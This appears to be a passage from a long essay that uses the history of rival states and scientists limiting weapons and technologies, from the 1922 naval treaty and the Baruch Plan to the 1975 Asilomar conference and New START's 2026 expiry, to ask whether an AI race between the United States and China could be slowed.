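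Wendt illustrates this with a first contact with aliens. If they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would fight. If they came in one ship and seemed to say they came in peace, we would stay alert but probably try to reassure them. There would be no galactic government in either case.

A single aggressive state might still force all the others to arm. Wendt concedes that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", but he thinks the damage depends on when the predator appears. States that already distrust each other will struggle to unite against it, while those that treat an attack on one as an attack on all may defeat it and remain friends afterwards.

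Wendt concludes that self-help is an institution and that realism is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because competitive power politics helps to create the insecurity it is meant to address. But he recognizes that self-help can be hard to change. Such a system rewards states that compete and punishes those that don't, much as in Dafoe's selection argument. Governments have also made commitments to voters and allies that would be damaging to break. Wendt grants that a realist could accept his account of how self-help arose and still think it almost impossible to change.

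His example of a deliberate attempt to transform it is Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Wendt describes four stages:

1. The Soviet consensus that capitalist and socialist states were bound to be in conflict broke down. The country couldn't keep up with the West, its government was losing legitimacy at home, and the West had given assurances that it did not intend to invade.
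2. Soviet leaders re-examined their old ideas and recognized that their own aggressive behavior had helped to sustain the conflict.
3. They changed their behavior. Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and cut Soviet forces by more than he asked of the West, partly to remove the West's excuse for distrusting him.
4. The West had to reward these moves. Without a response, they would have left the Soviet Union exposed and would soon have stopped.

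One of Gorbachev's early initiatives did fail for lack of a response. In August 1985 he suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. For AI, this suggests that a government could begin with a sacrifice that its rival can see, provided it can tolerate getting no response for a while.

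In a later book, *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt names four factors that can move states away from enmity: interdependence, common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint. The United States and China would have a common fate if either country's loss of control over AI could ruin both. They show less sign of growing more alike.

### The realist reply

The political scientist John Mearsheimer answered Wendt and like-minded critics in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). His theory makes five assumptions: no authority exists above states, every state has some ability to attack others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. None of these assumptions makes states aggressive by nature. But a state that trusts the wrong neighbor may not survive, and good intentions can change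 quickly, so even peaceful states arm themselves and look for an advantage.

Wendt objects that society would be impossible if people acted on the worst that could happen instead of on what will probably happen. But if the worst case is bad enough, it doesn't have to be likely. In the assurance game used earlier, whoever paces while the other races gets 1, and pacing is the better choice for anyone who is more than two-thirds sure of the other's restraint. Suppose the players are states, and falling behind means conquest, with a payoff of −10. If p is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is better only when

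3p − 10(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 0.96. A government could be 90 percent sure that its rival was sincere and still race.

The result changes if the risk of either state losing control of its AI makes mutual racing nearly as dangerous as falling behind. If the payoff for mutual racing drops from 2 to −9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold falls back to two-thirds. Uncertainty about intentions therefore justifies racing only if falling behind is also much worse than mutual racing, and people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

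Mearsheimer also complains that his critics can't explain why one way of thinking about world politics replaces another. When they try, he finds, they usually point to changes in the material world. Wendt's account of Gorbachev is open to this charge, since it begins partly with the Soviet failure to keep up with the West. If Moscow changed course mainly because it was losing, the case offers less hope for a race between two strong, confident rivals.

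In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz separated changes *in* the international system, which happen all the time, from changes *of* the system. Nuclear weapons greatly changed how some states protect themselves, but they created no authority above states. He argued that even if every state became a democracy, none could be sure that a friendly state would stay friendly. Russia's later conduct supports him to some extent. Its relations with the West were fairly friendly in the early 1990s and had collapsed by the time it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

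An agreement to pace AI might not need to last more than ten years if safety research could catch up in that time, even though a friendship between countries that lasted only ten years would disappoint anyone hoping for permanent peace.

Structural realism can sound fatalistic. Campbell Craig (2025) describes its view that scholars should put moral considerations aside because these can have no effect. Yet Mearsheimer writes that rival states can strike deals that roughly reflect their relative power and satisfy their worries about cheating, and he cites Cold War arms control agreements. He still expects each side to care whether the other gains more. A pause that froze AI capabilities would favor the country in the lead, so the other would probably want something in return.

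### How missile accuracy came to look natural

From the early 1960s to the mid-1980s, the typical miss distance of new American land-based nuclear missiles fell from about two kilometers to about 100 meters. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that greater accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technical progress.

The missiles used inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and other instruments on board track a missile's motion without outside signals. In the 1940s some scientists doubted that this could work over long distances, because an instrument inside a moving vehicle can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at MIT, worked on the problem for years while winning over the military officers who paid for the work. In 1953 his laboratory's new equipment guided a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles.

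That success did not settle how accurate missiles should become. A nuclear warhead that lands two kilometers off target can still devastate a city, and much greater accuracy is useful mainly for destroying protected targets such as missile silos. The US Navy built Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, chiefly to threaten cities, so it could accept less accuracy. The Air Force worried that Polaris would take over its role, since submarines were harder to destroy than missiles on land. It put more emphasis on attacking enemy weapons, which required accurate missiles.

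*Inventing Accuracy* traces the trend toward greater accuracy to a network of technologists, laboratories, firms, military services, doctrines and test practices. Many of these organizations stood to gain from further improvements. Civil airlines also bought inertial navigation systems, but they had little use for more accuracy once the error fell to about one nautical mile per hour of flight. Their suppliers competed more on reliability and cost.

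Expectations helped keep the trend going, because people who expect a technology to improve will pay for the work that improves it. MacKenzie later found a similar pattern in aircraft navigation. According to a review in Books & Culture, he concluded that the laser gyroscope became the industry's dominant technology largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Progress in AI also depends partly on facts of nature and partly on what organizations do. Researchers have found that language models' prediction errors fall fairly steadily as developers use more computing power to train them, and no government can change that relationship. But developers choose to buy the computing power, and their purchases have driven much of the progress. Stopping those purchases would probably be harder than stopping work on missile guidance, because AI has hundreds of millions of users and many investors, while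 missile guidance depended on a few military customers.

### Which parts of the AI race could people change?

Something that people once chose freely can become very hard to abandon. Economists call it path dependence when earlier choices narrow later ones. Most nuclear power plants, for example, use reactors cooled by ordinary water. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this owed much to the US Navy, which had adopted such reactors for its submarines. Manufacturers gained experience with the design and governments supported it, so it was far ahead before rival designs had a fair trial.

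AI may already be on a path like this, with data centers, careers and savings committed to rapid growth. Each year of racing increases the number of people who would lose from a slowdown. So to judge whether a feature of the race can change, it helps to ask who could change it and how soon, as well as whether people made it.

Laws are the clearest example of competitive structures that people made and can change. Antitrust law can discourage rivals from agreeing on how fast to work, but Congress wrote it and has made exceptions, including one for farmers' cooperatives in 1922. Export policy can change within months. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. By July, Nvidia said officials had promised to allow the sales again. Companies also choose their legal form, though the attempt to dismiss Altman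 showed that a charter may have little effect if a company's staff and backers want to carry on as before.

Investor expectations are just as much a human product, but nobody controls them, and no legislature can order investors to be patient. A law that slowed every developer might still change those expectations, because investors punish a company for falling behind its rivals, and a company doesn't fall behind if its rivals slow down too.

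Other features come from the technology itself. Much of AI is dual-use, meaning the same ability can help or harm. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. If developers try to remove the dangerous ability, they are likely to lose some of the useful one too.

AI models are also easy to copy, which is hard to change. A trained model is a set of computer files, and a thief with enough computing power can run it without repeating the research. Rivals can also learn from the news that a method works, as DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 suggests. Training a new frontier model costs far more, because it takes many thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Governments can therefore control the training of new models more easily than the spread of existing ones.

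Secrecy is partly technical and partly a matter of choice. A large data center is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Developers also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, although several used to publish much more of their research. They could share more safety findings with governments and each other without waiting for a technical breakthrough.

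## When have rival states agreed to limit a weapon?

If people can remake competitive structures, there should be cases of rivals doing so. States have tried several times to limit a weapon they were racing to build, with very mixed results. A treaty on battleships held for almost fifteen years. The three countries that agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere have kept to the agreement ever since. A plan to put atomic energy under international ownership never took effect, and the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on germ weapons that it had helped to write.

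### The Washington Naval Treaty (1922)

Britain, the United States and Japan finished the First World War on the same side, with the world's three strongest navies, and began an arms race with one another. Congress had approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. Japan was planning a fleet around eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, and by 1921 its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. Britain was deep in debt to the United States, but it ordered four huge battlecruisers that year to avoid falling behind.

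The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the other naval powers to Washington. On November 12, 1921, in a speech that his audience expected to be a polite welcome, he proposed that no country should start building a battleship for ten years. He then listed the ships each country would scrap. The United States would give up 30 ships totaling about 846,000 tons, including 15 still under construction on which it had already spent more than $330 million. He asked Britain to scrap about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000.

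Five countries signed a treaty the following February. It fixed the fleets of battleships and battlecruisers of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 and capped aircraft carriers. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

| | Battleships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
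| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Short histories, including one by the U.S. Navy, often round the two largest battleship figures to 500,000 and 300,000.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. The difference mattered to its naval planners, who believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent and 1.67 times at 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 if it had to, so Hughes had no reason to give way. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines, so an attacking fleet would have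 to fight a long way from a good harbor.

Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, thought the bargain could favor Japan because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. He was probably right, since the American economy was many times larger than Japan's and the ratio could have become much worse for Japan than 5:3 without a treaty.

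The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for no inspectors. It set out how to make a scrapped ship useless, and each country had to tell the others the main dimensions of any large warship it began. Otherwise the parties relied on battleships being hard to hide, since each took about three years to build in one of a handful of well-known shipyards. There was some cheating on smaller ships, such as Italy's Zara-class cruisers, which exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers by more than a tenth. No party built a secret battleship while the treaty lasted.

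According to *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides by the wargaming group Admiralty Trilogy, the countries scrapped over 1.6 million tons of battleships, a little less than Hughes had asked for. The US Navy used one of its own unfinished battleships, the *Washington*, as a target and sank it in 1924. Apart from two ships the treaty allowed Britain, none of the three main rivals began a new battleship until 1937.

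They competed in cruisers instead. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could have, and navies soon treated the maximum size as standard. By 1930 the British Empire had built or started 15 of the most heavily armed type and Japan had 12. In the summer of 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva, where they tried and failed to extend the limits to cruisers. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the Americans preferred fewer and larger ones. A second conference, in London in 1930, set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

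That success helped bring down the system. Many Japanese officers thought the ratios insulting and dangerous, and the London treaty applied a 60 percent ratio to heavy cruisers too. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced the treaty through, but a nationalist shot him a few months later, in November 1930, and he died of the wound the next year. Officers who supported naval limits lost their influence. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936. Britain laid down two new battleships the next day. Ten months later Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

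There is considerable truth in the objection that the treaty limited only what its members couldn't afford. The US Senate voted 74–0 for naval talks in May 1921, when Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships it had ordered in 1916. Moderates in Japan also supported the treaty because an arms race would have burdened the economy. For years afterwards, the United States didn't even build all the lighter ships it was free to build.

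But a shortage of money doesn't explain why the United States, the richest of the three, stopped. It could have outbuilt the others, and it scrapped ships it had already largely paid for. In 1921, none of the three could have been sure that its rivals would run out of money first. A shared wish to save money doesn't stop a race by itself, since each country still has to know that the others are saving too.

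The treaty had weaknesses too. It lasted only as long as Japan's leaders thought they were better off inside it. It also pushed money toward the aircraft carrier, which replaced the battleship. The parties could convert a few hulls due to be scrapped into carriers, and Japan did this with the unfinished *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### The Baruch Plan (1946)

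Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, so the race that officials hoped to prevent had hardly begun. Some of them expected the monopoly to be short. In September 1944, almost a year before the first test, senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how such warnings led to a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal. The committee took advice from experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and reported in March 1946. The experts thought inspection alone would never be enough, because the same uranium and the same plants can serve a power station or a bomb. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous facility.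 Inspectors would then not have to guess what a government meant to do with an enrichment plant, because any government that had one would be breaking the rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

The experts also considered what would happen if the system collapsed. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have a head start if governments seized the plants on their own soil.

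President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and changed it in ways that made it much harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted violators to face certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country to be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

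The main difficulty was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would first have to reveal where its mines and laboratories were. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs, along with a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, similarly argued at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

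The Soviet plan had the same fault, but it put the United States at risk instead. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented it on June 19, five days after Baruch spoke. It required countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and left each country to punish its own violators. The United States would have given up its bombs before finding out whether the Soviet Union was building any.

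Baruch and Gromyko spent much of the year arguing about the veto. Several critics considered this a side issue, because if a great power broke the agreement, the other countries were unlikely to let a Security Council rule decide whether they went to war. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union stopped work on the bomb during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945.

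On December 30, 1946, ten countries on the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable sent that day, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). Gromyko objected that a ban on the bomb should have come first. The vote made the Soviet Union look more isolated than it was. Earlier that month, Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained about American inflexibility. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and produced no agreement. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

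Historians disagree about whether any of this could have gone differently. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was overdetermined, meaning it had so many causes that neither removing one of them nor better diplomacy would have prevented it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Stalin like a threat to his rule. American officials also saw little reason to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium to build a bomb soon.

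Documents from Stalin's files partly support them, showing that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, which looks like a real concession. But the historian David Holloway, introducing the documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. It suited him to criticize the American plan while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative.

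Others put more weight on the American side. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other demanded. Shane Maddock describes Baruch's plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, and if he is right, its rejection is weak evidence of how Stalin would have answered a serious offer. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

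Gromyko recalled forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. That understanding leaves some doubt about the "never", because a leader who is certain that his rival will keep its bombs will build his own in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. We therefore can't tell from Stalin's refusal which game he was in. But he also had reasons to build that didn't depend on what Truman would do. He thought he could catch up, and he doesn't seem to have feared an arms race very much. The case for a missed opportunity is therefore weak, at least while Stalin was alive.

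Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI governance researchers tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning, though some want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing hydrogen bombs. Each needed tests to develop new warheads, and each worried about what the other was learning from its tests. People far from the test sites worried about fallout. In March 1954 an American bomb tested at Bikini exploded with more than twice the power its designers had expected and showered radioactive ash on 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests,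 in milk and in children's teeth.

Big demonstrations followed, especially in England, as the American negotiator Alexander Akalovsky recalls in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). According to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), the scientific basis for a treaty came from the first report of a United Nations scientific committee on radiation in 1958.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a long series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. By November the United States and Britain had stopped too, and for almost three years none of the three tested anything. Each had promised separately to stop, without a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it didn't resume testing. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet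 Union began testing again in September 1961, and within two months it had set off the largest man-made explosion in history. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

The Cuban missile crisis came in October of that year, when the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, saw much of the diplomacy himself. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, he dates the growth of some trust between the two leaders from the crisis's peaceful end.

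The unsolved problem was how to check on underground tests. Radioactive debris reveals an explosion in the air, even from thousands of miles away. Distant instruments could detect the shaking from an underground explosion, but at the time they couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. In December 1962 Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections and offered two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Americans wanted more, but according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev considered more than three a year tantamount to spying.

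On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. On July 2 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but proposed a ban that left out underground tests. With no inspections to argue about, the negotiators in Moscow needed only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to test in the atmosphere, in space or under water. The treaty set up no inspectorate, and each country would monitor the others with its own instruments.

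The table adds up the yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

| | In the air or under water: US, USSR, Britain | In the air: France, China | Underground: all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1945–1962** | 453 | 4 | 95 |
| **1963** | 4 | 0 | 46 |
| **1964–1996** | 0 | 69 | 1,377 |

The three signatories stopped testing in the air completely. France and China hadn't signed, and they continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The average person's yearly radiation dose from worldwide fallout fell from about 130 microsieverts in 1963 to about 10 in recent years, according to the website Nuclear Power, which cites the United Nations committee. Natural sources give the average person about 2,400 a year. At its height, fallout added around 5 percent to that, a small increase for any one person, though it affected everyone on Earth.

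The treaty looks much less impressive as a limit on the arms race. About 70 percent of all the tests in the table took place after 1963, and the yearly average rose from 31 before that year to 44 afterwards. To win over his generals and the Senate, Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground tests. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine. Some underground explosions also leaked radioactive gas across borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Washington and Moscow had reasons to keep quiet about each other's leaks.

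The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground nuclear tests, required the Soviet military to give up the only method of testing it knew well. The Soviet Union had carried out just two underground tests by the end of 1962, while the United States had carried out 89 and so gave up little that it still needed. The total number of Soviet tests fell from 79 in 1962 to none in 1963 and nine in 1964, and it did not exceed 31 in any later year. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because 1962 was an exceptional year after a long pause.

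The treaty is still in force. States did not agree to ban all nuclear explosions until 1996, and that ban has never formally taken effect because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

### The Biological Weapons Convention (1972)

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The Army had been developing them since 1943 and had produced anthrax, tularemia and several other agents. Over the next few years it destroyed its stocks and converted much of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research.

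Nixon was under some public pressure. Critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 near a site where the Army was testing nerve gas. The stronger argument was strategic. His advisers saw germ weapons as slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country that could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also warned officials that germ weapons could be terribly destructive and cheap enough for poor countries to make, so the United States would be foolish to show others how to make them.

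Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from the harder problem of chemical ones. The Soviet Union resisted separating the two until March 1971. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. They promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they had within nine months.

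The convention had no inspectors and no organization to carry out inspections. A vaccine factory and an anthrax factory can use the same tanks, and a small amount of a germ can be grown into a large amount within days, so most governments doubted that inspections would find much. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself there.

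The Soviet Union began a vast new biological weapons program at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 its leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that used civilian biotechnology as a cover. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole program employed about 60,000 people at its height. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that was built to make about 300 tons of anthrax within a year if war came. According to Alibek, the military also stockpiled smallpox, which the Soviet Union had helped eradicate.

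In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth and accused Moscow of a violation the next year, but they couldn't prove it, and Meselson thought the official explanation plausible for a time. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been on one day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and ordered it to stop, though Russia has never fully opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors.

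The Soviet case is strong evidence that an agreement nobody can check is worthless. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention, also made anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1980s. But the American program did end, and most of the nearly 190 countries that now belong to the convention appear never to have had a germ weapons program. It is hard to know how many of them the convention restrained, since germ weapons may not have appealed to them anyway.

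Nixon's decision made the treaty possible, but it is also a weak example for people who hope that one country's restraint will inspire another's. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought the announcement was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that US intelligence had used double agents to tell Moscow that the American program was continuing in secret, hoping the Soviets would waste money. If so, the deception may have given the Soviets some grounds for suspicion and encouraged the program that the treaty was meant to prevent. But the evidence for this is thin, and the Soviet military had wanted such weapons for decades.

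Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were of little use to the United States because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but still spent heavily on biological ones, so nuclear powers did not all consider them useless. Because the United States had nuclear weapons, it came to little harm from keeping an agreement that the Soviet Union was breaking, although holding back alone is the worst result in the earlier payoff tables.

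Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. The Bush administration argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefense research.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

For more than fifty years after 1972, the United States and Russia, or the Soviet Union before it, had at least one agreement limiting their largest nuclear weapons. The last was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no binding limits on these weapons.

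New START had been weakening for years. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. Putin later offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump declined.

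The main American objection was that the treaty left out China, whose arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). That is still a small fraction of what either Russia or the United States has. China has long said that the other two should make deep cuts before it joins any negotiation. This dispute about who should act first is much like the one in 1946.

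Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They repeated an old statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said China had offered to stop its buildup if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. He called such cuts "hard to do psychologically", The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* reports. Xi did not repeat the demand that the others cut first, though one omission from a speech is weak evidence that China has dropped it.

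Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the promised dialogue among the United States, Russia and China useful but badly insufficient. The three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament, and no negotiations on new limits are under way. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* is somewhat more hopeful. It notes that Washington and Moscow still carry out other Cold War agreements, such as those on warning each other before certain missile launches, and that China could join arrangements like these. More ambitiously, all three might promise to stay below the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway.

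The halt to nuclear explosions is also under strain. In the fall of 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explains that nobody was sure what he meant because a different department does that work and already tests weapons in many ways without nuclear explosions. American officials have since accused China of secret explosions. North Korea is the only country confirmed to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, most recently in 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

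The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests is not in force, but its monitoring system mostly works. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the system, said in the interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that more than 90 percent of its planned 337 stations and laboratories were ready. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but still operates the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, where 188 countries can use it.

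## When have scientists and companies agreed to hold back a technology?

Scientists and companies can't sign arms treaties, but they decide much of what happens in civilian laboratories. In 1974, molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments before any law required it. In 2024, a group of biologists warned against making mirror-image bacteria, which some of them had hoped to build. The makers of ozone-depleting chemicals resisted limits for more than a decade before supporting them. Researchers and doctors have mostly refrained from making gene-edited babies, with one famous exception.

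How much we can learn from these cases depends on how badly people wanted to go ahead, and we can learn little from those where hardly anyone did.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

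By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method for joining DNA from different organisms that was simple enough for many laboratories to copy. In July 1974 Paul Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group could not enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have defied it.

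About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They settled on graded containment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. These included physical barriers, such as airlocks and sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, including any with DNA from the most dangerous germs.

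The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a laboratory built for deadly viruses. Most work with human DNA required either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory and a very weak strain of bacteria. Local committees checked that researchers complied, and the NIH could withdraw grants from those who didn't. The guidelines didn't cover private companies, though many said they would follow them.

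The rules were a handicap in the race to clone the gene for human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert flew to a British military laboratory to work under P4 conditions, but its samples were contaminated and it cloned the rat gene by mistake. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, won. It had built its gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, so the strictest rules did not apply.

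Some researchers broke the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Its leaders had to explain this at a Senate hearing but suffered no lasting penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried to treat two patients, in Israel and Italy, with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost several grants and had to resign as head of his division.

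The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. Experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared. For example, DNA from a mouse tumor virus was far less infectious inside *E. coli* than the virus was by itself. By the early 1980s most experiments with the standard laboratory strain needed only ordinary precautions. No epidemic has come from recombinant bacteria, but if the danger was small to begin with, the guidelines did little to prevent one.

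Scientists had strong incentives to proceed. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* predicted that the methods would revolutionize molecular biology, though they had no practical use yet. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and the patent eventually earned about $250 million. But the pause covered only certain experiments and lasted seven months before the conference relaxed it. Scientists who observed it had plenty of other work and good reason to expect that they could soon resume the postponed experiments. The case is therefore good evidence that ambitious rivals will accept a short, narrow delay on trust, but weak evidence that they would accept a long one.

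Some historians think Asilomar has a better reputation than it deserves. Luis Campos of Rice University calls it "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). By his account, the participants began drafting guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Most of the discussion was technical, and the people whom the technology might affect had no real part in it.

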